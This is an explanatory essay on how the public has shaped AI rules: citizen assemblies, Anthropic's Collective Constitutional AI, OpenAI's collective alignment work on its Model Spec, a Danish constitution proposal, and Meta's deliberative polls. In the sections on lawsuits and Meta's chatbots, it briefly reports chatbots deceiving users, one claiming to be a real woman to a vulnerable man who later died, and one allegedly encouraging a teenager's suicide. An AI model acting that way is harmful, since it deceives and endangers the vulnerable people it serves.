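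In their essay, Landemore and Tang treat the race as a "stag hunt", a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if they trust the others to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get 4 if both slow down. A company that races gets 3 whatever its rival does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Each should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that the other will, since 0.75 × 4 = 3. The companies would therefore slow down without being forced if each were reassured that the other would too. Landemore and Tang think the same is true of the United States and China, and that American companies use the race with China as their best excuse for avoiding regulation at home.

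On this account, reassurance takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. For verification, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply limits the companies set, can't easily reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A randomly selected global assembly would have no stake in any company or country winning.

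The assembly's findings would make each side more confident that the others were keeping to the agreed pace, and would make it embarrassing to break away, but they would not be legally binding. Landemore's solo essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, from a month earlier, describes the hoped-for effect more fully. In it, a global assembly would complete a "constitution" for AI with the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and states that ignored it would lose standing. They might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. Landemore concedes that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day.

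The most serious objection is that the race may not be a stag hunt. If the example is changed so that a company that races while its rival slows down gets 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and a trustworthy report that the rival has slowed down only makes racing more attractive. President Trump seems to see the contest this way. When he rejected calls for a slowdown in September, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead is worth much less than Trump thinks if racing might ruin everyone, including the winner. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and an assembly could help only if governments trusted its judgement about the danger more than their own advisers'.

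It is also unclear why governments would listen. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and the administration still refused. An assembly could give better-informed reasons than a poll, but the administration probably already knows what the public wants. The assembly's independence makes it harder to get governments to listen, because if no government or company commissions it, none has promised to respond to it. The Swiss assembly was in the same position. Landemore's August essay suggests that the UN convene the final global assembly, which would give it more standing but would also involve the governments that the later proposal wants to keep at a distance.

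Time is another difficulty. In 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be enough time for a full global process, with assemblies in as many countries as possible. The August plan therefore starts with an online consultation that AI companies would run through their own chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people. A draft could be ready within months. Participants would then test it in online discussions, and national and global assemblies could replace it later.

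That first stage would be quick, but it would depend on the companies whose conduct is in question. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The models that summarised users' answers could also distort them. A comparison of 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. If a careful assembly met too early, its members could judge only the dangers they had heard about, and governments might keep citing their answer after the technology had changed.

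## Has public input changed the written rules AI models are trained on?

Public input has changed these rules at least twice, both times in small ways. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, added a principle on disability to Claude's rules that came from an online vote by about 1,000 Americans. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reworded a passage on political content after about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers. Each company decided what to adopt and wrote the final text.

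A company can change the written rules for its AI models without a parliamentary majority, so a public proposal faces fewer obstacles than one from a climate assembly. But a new rule doesn't change what a model does until the developer has trained the model to follow it.

### How a written principle affects a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. In the second step, people usually compare pairs of answers, and the developer rewards the model for answers like the ones they preferred. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method leaves the values unstated and spread over many individual choices. People can read, cite and dispute the values in a written constitution.

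Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, hands many of those choices to a model that judges answers by written principles.

1. The model answers a difficult prompt, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model writes two answers to another prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic uses many such judgements to train a scoring model, which can give any answer a score.
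3. Anthropic trains the original model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly.

If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that the judge picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). An answer should be picked 73 per cent of the time if it is one point ahead, and 88 per cent if it is two points ahead. A new principle changes some of the judge's choices, which changes the scores and then the answers the model learns to give.

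One principle in a long list has a limited effect. In the version of the method that Anthropic described in 2023, the judge drew one principle from the list for each comparison. If the list has 75 equally likely principles, each guides about one comparison in 75. In many of those comparisons the principle will be irrelevant, for example when the judge has to apply a principle about disability to two answers about tax.

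OpenAI's Model Spec is less closely tied to training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves open how to produce it. The text usually describes how OpenAI expects its models to behave up to three months ahead, so current models may not match it yet. Models also fall short of it because training can't cover every situation, and because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and reports broad improvement over time.

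Whichever method the developer uses, the model has to apply general words to situations nobody foresaw. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the model to a judge, who works from both rules and past cases. Each company's project started with one of the two. Anthropic asked the public for general rules, while OpenAI asked people to judge particular cases and then tried to find rules that fit their judgements.

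### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran its project in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology. Claude already had a constitution, which Anthropic's staff had compiled mainly from existing documents, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules the AI company DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow. The partners wanted to see what would happen if the public chose the principles.

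The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population by age, sex, income and region. On Polis, an online voting platform, the participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. They averaged fewer than 40 votes each, so a typical participant saw only a small part of the list. They received no balanced briefing and held no discussions.

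The voters fell into two groups, and most statements were popular in both. The groups disagreed about a minority of statements, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

To pick statements that both groups supported, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. It multiplies the share of voters in one group who agreed with a statement by the share in the other group, with a small correction for statements that few people saw.

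| Invented example | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Statement B | 98% | 45% | 82% | 0.98 × 0.45 = 0.44 |

Statement B would win a simple vote, but A scores higher because the smaller group also likes it. The measure protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from other participants for the software to identify them as a group.

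The organisers then edited the statements into a constitution of 75 principles. They removed duplicates, hateful or irrelevant remarks, and demands that training couldn't meet. They also merged similar ideas and rewrote the rest in the form that the AI judge needed, so a statement that an AI should do something became an instruction to choose the response that does it most. These steps were reasonable, but each required judgement. The organisers had also supplied the first statements, which gave early participants an idea of what a rule should look like.

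About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Most of its principles came from participants' own statements rather than existing documents.

Anthropic then trained two fairly small models, one on each constitution, and compared them.

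| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Social bias, across nine characteristics such as age, disability and race | The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine |
| Language understanding and mathematics | About the same |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by people who used the models | About the same |
| Political views | Similar |
| Answers on contentious topics | The model with the public's constitution more often recast the matter in a positive way, where the other tended to refuse |

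In the bias test, a model reads a short story about two people and answers a question that the story doesn't settle, such as which of them is bad with computers. The answer counts as biased if the model picks the older person instead of answering that it can't tell. The difference in bias between the two models was largest for disability and physical appearance.

The experiment is good evidence that the public's text changed how a model behaved, because Anthropic could train a second model without that text and compare the two. No such comparison is possible for Berlin's climate policy, which nobody can rerun without its assembly.

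The experiment is weaker evidence that public authorship mattered. The public's constitution contained more about balance and accessibility, and a model trained to value those things will probably be more willing to say that it can't tell who is bad with computers. A few Anthropic employees could have written the same principles and got the same result. The public contributed by giving balance and accessibility more weight than Anthropic's own list had. The experiment also doesn't show which of the 75 principles reduced the bias.

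### What reached Claude

The model trained on the public's constitution was a research experiment, but one principle from the research reached a product. According to the technical documentation for the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024, the company added a principle to Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights and came from the research on Collective Constitutional AI.

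This probably counts as causal influence by the standards applied to Berlin's assembly. The principle was not in the earlier constitution, Anthropic named the public exercise as its source, and the path from the exercise to the principle was short. Anthropic does gain from appearing to listen, and adopting the principle required little of it, much like the Berlin recommendation to lobby the federal government. But if the company had wanted only the credit, it could have attributed many more than one of the 75 principles to the public.

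How much the principle changed Claude's behaviour is unknown. Anthropic reported that the Claude 3 models were less biased than their predecessors on the same test. But those models were also more capable, and their training differed in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to a single line in the constitution. To measure that line's effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it.

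The 2023 vote has a much weaker connection to the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The new document replaced the list of short rules with long explanations of Anthropic's reasoning, addressed to Claude. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise relies on the model's judgement. Its main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, and it draws on the experience of other Anthropic researchers. The company said it had also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, which is a different kind of consultation from a vote by 1,000 members of the public. Any effect the 2023 participants had on the new text most likely came through what Anthropic's staff had learned from the experiment.

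Beltoft and colleagues call this direction "troubling". The 2023 constitution drew on sources with some authority outside the company, whereas the new one rests on Anthropic's own arguments. They call the new constitution illegitimate because they hold that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free discussion. By that standard, the 2023 constitution, which staff compiled partly from Apple's terms of service, was not legitimate either. The new version also includes Anthropic's reasons, which makes it easier for outsiders to say where they think the company is wrong.

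### OpenAI's grants and first pilots

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it.

The ten winning teams mostly built methods and tested them on a small scale. One asked 500 Americans what ChatGPT should consider when responding to someone with a moral problem, such as a girl considering an abortion, and mapped which values people thought wisest. Another used online collective dialogues to draft policies, on subjects such as medical advice, that different parts of the public could all support. In January 2024 OpenAI reported difficulties, including that people's views changed often and that people with limited access to digital technology were hard to reach.

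The grants' clearest result was a new OpenAI team, Collective Alignment, set up to gather public input and build it into the company's models. Tyna Eloundou, one of the team's founding members, was also a core contributor to the 2025 project. The grants are therefore connected to a changed rule through a new team and a new method, not through any text that the grant winners' participants wrote.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. For the revision, it ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that early insights from these studies "directly informed some modifications", but also that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The claim of influence may well be true, but the document does not identify the modifications, so nobody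 outside the company can compare the text before and after.

### How the August 2025 project worked

The next project is much better documented. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. The project then followed these steps.

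1. Researchers used a model to write prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. The subjects came from parts of the Model Spec, such as those on fairness, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation.
2. They produced four answers to each prompt. Three represented different opinions about how a model should respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models.
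3. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked the four answers and explained the ranking. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own.
4. A "Model Spec Ranker", which was a reasoning model with instructions to apply the document, ranked the same four answers.
5. Researchers looked for the places where the participants and the ranker disagreed most, and drafted changes to the Spec that might close the gap.
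6. The proposals went through OpenAI's internal review.

Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing the four answers in pairs, random rankings would agree about 50 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around what a model should be willing to say in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

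The 80 per cent measures agreement between the ranker and participants, not public approval of the Spec, which participants never read. The ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected the rankings. A useful check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Spec and see how far agreement fell.

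OpenAI drafted proposals in two ways. In the first, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote possible changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each one. In the second, a reasoning model handled every step, looking for patterns of disagreement, proposing new wording, and keeping the wording that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'.

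The automated method can handle far more responses, but it favours wording that works on one particular ranker, so a different model might have led to different changes. The researcher also inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where what participants wanted already fitted the Spec's principles. It warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. This limits public input where it would matter most, because nobody outside OpenAI can switch off a top-level rule, whereas a user who dislikes a default tone can ask for a different one.

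| Subject | OpenAI's decision | The reason | The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The existing wording left room for doubt | Contains the new wording |
| Political content tailored to a person or group | Refused, although many participants wanted more of it | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale | Still prohibits it, at the highest level |
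| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off, although a large share supported it | Safe use needs more research and product work | Still prohibits it outside contexts such as science, history and art |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the passage on political content before and after the change. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign. The new wording appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version published two months after the project, along with an example in which the model writes a speech in favour of a candidate at a user's request.

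The proposed change therefore became part of the published rules. However, it was a clarification, and the old text had arguably allowed the same speech. In practice, it would lead models to refuse such requests less often. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to compare refusals before and after the change with everything else held constant.

OpenAI's usage rules also limit what people can do with the clause. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets a person draft a speech for someone to deliver but prohibits mass-producing campaign emails, posts or calls, so the clause mainly helps someone who wants one speech or essay.

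Two other passages in the October version resemble the project's results. Under one, models should respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person has not mentioned suicide. Its example is a user who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The other is an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy", with a note that it may criticise pseudoscientific practices.

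These matches don't prove that the project changed the rules, and the passage on suicide has another strong explanation. On 26 August 2025, the day before OpenAI published the project, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The lawsuit gave OpenAI ample reason to tighten its rules on self-harm even without the project. The example about conversion therapy has no such obvious alternative explanation, but one researcher's worry about needless refusals could just as easily have led to it.

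The two refusals are clear, and OpenAI gave reasons for both, which many governments do not do. OpenAI explains the ban on tailored persuasion with an example in the Spec, in which a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model offers only general arguments, because if it argued from his age and family, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence. Participants' request about erotica repeated one that OpenAI had been hearing from users and developers since 2024.

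### No discussion and no vote

Participants ranked answers alone, without deliberating together, and could not see the criteria that others had written. They did not see the final proposals and had no vote on whether OpenAI should adopt them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an AI news site's report on the project, concludes that the provider, not the surveyed public, still has the final say.

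OpenAI calls the project an early-stage experiment and acknowledges that the sample was small by global standards and that researchers chose the prompts in advance. It did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they meant. It also worries that people may not see a heavily automated process as legitimate, because they find the automated parts hard to follow.

The most important limit for the two refusals is that participants judged each answer in isolation. They could prefer a more explicit story without thinking about how a company would keep it from children, or a tailored political message without considering what happens when millions of people can request one. OpenAI turned both requests down because of these risks. It had never put the risks to the public, so it would be unfair to say it overruled an informed public.

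Deliberation sometimes changes minds on such questions, as it did in Taiwan's online assembly on whether platforms should disclose their algorithms, and it could have done so here. If participants had heard OpenAI's case against tailored persuasion and still wanted it, the company would have found its decision harder to explain. If they had changed their minds, its rule would have gained some public support. OpenAI accepts that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

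The October Spec includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped, but in practice OpenAI decides what the document says. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approve the final version. Public input is one source of proposals, alongside problems found in testing, changes in company policy and new products. Unlike the Scottish Government, which had to answer its assembly, the reviewers do not have to answer proposals from the public.

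OpenAI's researchers have since used the same participants' work for a different purpose. In January 2026, they released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains the criteria that participants wrote and rated, about 15,000 for 986 prompts after cleaning. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. On average, about 17 people assessed each prompt, which is very few for a question that divides countries.

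The team then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, which makes the criteria a poor guide to what any one person wants. They are a fair guide to what a group prefers, since they matched the average ranking of everyone who saw a prompt on about 75 per cent of pairs. This figure is higher because averaging partly cancels out individual differences.

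Researchers can use the dataset to measure how far a model's answers are from participants' preferences. A shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, makes this easier but often reflects the dominant views in the group. Hitzig and colleagues present both versions as tools for studying disagreement, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They did not propose the criteria as amendments to the Model Spec.

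### A constitution for a publicly funded model

Some governments now fund their own AI models, often called sovereign models. Beltoft and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark argue that a public model should have a constitution that citizens help to write and keep revising. Without one, they argue, a country will at best inherit the values of the large AI companies, which design their models for use everywhere and answer to no particular electorate. A public programme has a clearer mandate, and its critics can hold a government responsible.

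In their Danish example, a first draft could start from existing law, such as the Danish constitution and the EU's AI Act. It could also draw on the ethical codes of doctors, journalists and social workers, who have dealt with many of the situations a model in public services would face, and on a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust among their most important values. Any citizen could then propose or challenge a provision, and a committee of citizens and model developers would decide.

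In the most original part of the plan, the committee would record disagreement by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, left out statements that divided its two groups. "Underdetermined" means that a question is deliberately left open until someone applies the document, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

A provision would count as contested only if people still disagreed after informed discussion, if they split along social group lines, and if the disagreement was about values rather than facts. For example, most members might want a public model to discuss assisted dying neutrally, while a religious minority wants it to always mention the case against. The constitution would include both versions, with equal standing and a record of who supported each and why, so everyone could see if the same group lost every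 time.

The model still has to respond when a user asks about assisted dying. It could present both positions, follow the majority's version by default, or pass the question to a human. Under the plan, the people who train and deploy the model make that choice, so the minority's text could stay in the document without ever affecting an answer.

Beltoft and colleagues also tested whether hostile participants could disrupt the process. They simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens drawn by lot. In one attack, bad actors among the citizens proposed harmful provisions. In the other, they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run passed if at least 90 per cent of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95 per cent of runs passed when bad actors made up as much as 55 per cent of citizens in the first attack, or 80 per cent in the second.

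These limits depend heavily on the assumption that every developer acts in good faith. Developers make up half of the committee, so when half of the citizens are hostile, three quarters of the committee is still honest. The next table shows the results when at least three quarters of citizens were hostile and used a mixture of the two attacks.

| Share of committee seats held by developers | Typical share of adopted provisions that were harmless |
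|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

Taken literally, the table implies that developers should hold at least three quarters of the seats, which would give control back to the people who are meant to share it. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this would reduce citizens' real power. A simulation with dishonest developers would support the opposite conclusion. The simulation behind the table also assumes that every provision is in fact either harmful or harmless, but contested provisions exist because people can disagree about values without anyone being mistaken.

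A backlog built up even when nobody was hostile. In each round, citizens submitted 20 proposals as well as challenges to existing provisions, but the committee could deal with only 20 items. After 100 rounds, 465 items were waiting. The real committee would need staff, money and a way of deciding what to read first.

Nobody has yet trained a model through this process, and the plan does not legally oblige a developer to use the result. Its proponents recognise that a developer could invite contributions and then ignore them, which they call "participation washing". They say this is hard to prevent by design, and they can only urge developers to take the contributions seriously. A government that pays for the model could make the committee's approval a condition of the funding, which neither Anthropic's voters nor OpenAI's participants could demand.

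## What did technology companies change after running deliberative polls?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly credits its deliberative polls for one new feature, a tool that mutes swearing strangers in virtual reality. It also says the polls shaped its AI chatbots, but it identifies no decision that outsiders could check. Its later rules on romantic chatbots allowed something that more than 70 per cent of participants in each country had wanted to prevent.

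Between 2022 and 2025 Meta brought more than 10,000 people into six "community forums", most of them run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants received briefings, questioned experts and discussed the proposals with each other, unlike the people Anthropic and OpenAI consulted about their models' rules.

### Bullying in virtual spaces

Meta first ran a small pilot on misleading climate posts. It then chose harassment in closed virtual spaces as its first large topic, so that the results could guide Horizon Worlds, its virtual reality app. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, Harris (2022) said the recommendations were non-binding but promised that Meta would respond publicly and explain any action it would take.

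In the December 2022 poll, more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries deliberated online in 23 languages, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. Participants rated 56 proposals, many of them about members-only spaces.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
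|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have access to video from these spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Where bullying is repeated, the space's creator should have to take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Where bullying is repeated, platforms should act against the creator | 57% | 67% |
| Where bullying is repeated, platforms should remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Participants preferred mild measures to severe ones. By the end, 85 per cent wanted users to get a warning when they enter a space with repeated bullying, but only 45 per cent wanted to ban its creator from opening more members-only spaces.

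Stanford published the results in June 2023. The same day, Clegg (2023) wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that the forum had given Meta "valuable insights". He announced another forum but named no action Meta would take on harassment.

### The claim about mute assist

In October 2023 Meta began testing "mute assist" in Horizon Worlds, according to Lokmat Times' *Meta's Horizon Worlds new feature lets you 'mute' people with foul language* (2023). The feature detects offensive language and either mutes the speaker or offers the listener a quick way to do so. Meta later extended it to public worlds, where creators can switch it on or off, according to Meta's release notes. Meta did not mention the forum in its notes for either the first test or the extension.

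By September 2025, Meta had credited the forum on its website, saying it had "played a direct role" in adding mute assist to the tools available to creators. Mute assist was still the only specific feature mentioned in Meta's overview of the forums in June 2026.

The forum could have influenced mute assist, since the first test came ten months after the poll. Participants also saw a clear role for platforms in protecting people in public spaces. But Meta was working on the problem before the forum. When it launched Horizon Worlds in Britain in 2022, it introduced a setting that garbled strangers' voices. Stanford also highlighted other measures, such as warnings and courses for creators, but not mute assist. Meta's wording may mean only that the forum influenced the decision to give creators control of the feature, not the decision to build it.

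On the scale of influence used for government panels, mute assist rates as a match with the poll's results, with an unconfirmed claim that the poll helped cause it. Meta's claim is more specific than a minister's praise, but the company benefits from making it and hasn't published what it planned before the poll or who changed their mind. Meta's separate page on the 2022 forum doesn't mention mute assist and describes the forum as a pilot "to establish proof of concept" (Meta).

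### Principles for chatbots

Participants in the next forum, in October 2023, discussed what principles should guide how chatbots interact with users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals over a weekend. Another 1,108 people formed the control group.

The polling company YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. The organisers invited some of these volunteers and put the rest in the control group, so people in both groups were willing to deliberate. The comparison is still imperfect, because only 39 per cent of those invited took part, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. Those who attended the weekend event may have been unusually keen.

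Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of the event by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. In Brazil, participants' average rating for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale of 0 to 10. The control group's rating rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect was a fall of about 1.15 points. This was the largest effect in any of the four countries.

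They made this comparison for 36 proposals in each country, 144 in all, and found statistically significant effects in 30. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals any effect was too small for the study to detect.

| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
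| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48% | 42 → 40% | 38 → 54% | 39 → 43% |
| They should be as human-like as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63% | 53 → 58% | 46 → 62% | 47 → 52% |
| They should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30% | 34 → 25% | 45 → 38% | 44 → 34% |
| They should limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78% | 78 → 78% | 70 → 77% | 68 → 73% |

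The largest increase was in Spain, where support for human-like chatbots rose by 16 points. Among Americans, support for preventing a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role rose from 43 to 58 per cent.

Meta's summary exaggerated how much participants' views changed. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that participants' "perspectives" changed by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. In Chang and colleagues' results, the 20.5-point change was in knowledge rather than in views about what Meta should do. It was the rise in the share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate".

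### What Meta says it did with the results

In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the poll helped shape some of its "most foundational choices" about generative AI products. It gives three examples that can be compared with the poll's results.

| What Meta says the poll informed | Closest result after deliberation |
|---|---|
| Features that tell users about AI activity, such as notifications | No more than 5 per cent in any country thought it unnecessary to tell users they were talking to a bot |
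| Its approach to chatbots' memory | Between 74 and 84 per cent supported using past conversations if the user is informed |
| A more neutral default for AI agents | About two thirds or more wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default |

All three are matches, but Meta doesn't date the decisions or describe its earlier plans. It also had other reasons to make the first two. Competitors were adding memory to their chatbots, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024, two months before Stanford published the results. The third claim is the most promising because Meta says the forum helped a team of design and product experts make the decision. The case that the forum influenced the decision would be much stronger if one of those experts explained what the team would have chosen without it.

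Clegg had hoped the principles would also inform Meta's models. But Meta, unlike Anthropic, does not name any change it made to a model's written rules because of public input.

### Romantic chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages, but continued to allow romantic role-play with adults.

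The forum recruited only adults, and none of its proposals was about children. But between 73 and 78 per cent of participants in each country wanted developers to train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only. Neither Broxmeyer nor Meta's later account mentions this result, although it was one of the clearest in the poll.

Other answers gave Meta's policy some support. In all four countries, more participants favoured than opposed letting users interact with chatbots in any way they like within the law. But support was only about 37 per cent for a similar proposal that explicitly included romantic relationships. In Brazil, 64 per cent supported the general proposal and 38 per cent supported the one that mentioned romance. The answers to the more specific proposal are better evidence of what people thought about romantic chatbots, and Meta's rules went against them.

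Meta's record on human-like chatbots is less clear. Participants in every country accepted them if users were informed, and Meta labels its chatbots as AI. But Reuters described a Meta chatbot that repeatedly told a cognitively impaired American man that it was a real woman and invited him to visit. He died after a fall on the way. The chat carried an AI notice, which would have satisfied most participants, since they preferred a notice at sign-up or every few questions to one with every answer. But they hadn't considered a chatbot that contradicts the notice by claiming to be human.

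### AI agents

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user, with 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided that users have control and know what is happening, and preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear.

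Participants also became more positive about AI itself. The share who thought it had a positive impact on their lives rose from 76 to 88 per cent in Turkey and from 77 to 89 per cent in Nigeria. In its account of this forum, Meta names no product or policy that changed as a result. Just before the event, Meta (2024) had described the previous year's input as "important in shaping" its continuing work, again without giving an example.

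In November 2025 Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in an "industry-wide forum". Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to consider how people should use AI agents and where agents would be most valuable. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefing material, and some of them answered participants' questions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.

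Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of inferring them from a user's language or location. Neither account gives before-and-after figures for these proposals or a comparison with a control group, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed to these views.

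None of the companies publicly committed to changing a product when Stanford announced the results. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already "key focus areas" for the company. Rob Sherman of Meta praised the collaboration. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, said more companies would join a second forum later in 2026.

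If one of these companies now makes its agent ask before spending a user's money, the change will match the participants' views but may not result from the poll. A payments company already has a reason to add this safeguard, because customers complain about purchases they didn't approve.

### Why shifts in opinion are hard to trace

If a jury recommends a warning at the entrance to certain virtual spaces, anyone can check later whether the warning is there. Meta's polls instead produced percentages for dozens of proposals, so someone had to decide which results counted as recommendations.

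Even the organisers' interpretation of the results involves judgement. In the 2022 results, the Stanford lab treated 63 per cent support for making certain spaces less visible as guidance to platforms. It listed stopping the creators of those spaces from making money among the measures that participants "declined to endorse", although 54 per cent supported it. The size of a shift in opinion alone doesn't show how much weight a result deserves. German support for keeping chatbots to friendly companionship hardly changed, but it was among the strongest views in the poll, and Chang and colleagues stress that opinions people still hold after hearing the opposing arguments also deserve attention.

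Meta also chooses the topics, chose the four countries for the 2023 poll, and decides what to do with the results. Its criteria favour broad questions with several possible answers, and it says the findings can "influence multiple different decisions" over time (Meta). Broad questions are sensible when products change every few months, but they also make it easier for a company to find a later feature that fits the answer.

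Researchers in Berlin could at least read the city's climate plans from before its assembly, but Meta's product plans are private. Meta could make its claims about the polls' influence much easier to check if it published what it intends to do about each proposal before a poll and responded to each result afterward.

### The charge of public relations

Critics of corporate consultation suspect that companies use it to look democratic without giving up any power. Beltoft and colleagues warn about "participation washing" in general, and their warning could apply to Meta, which sponsors its forums and has reported few changes that resulted from them.

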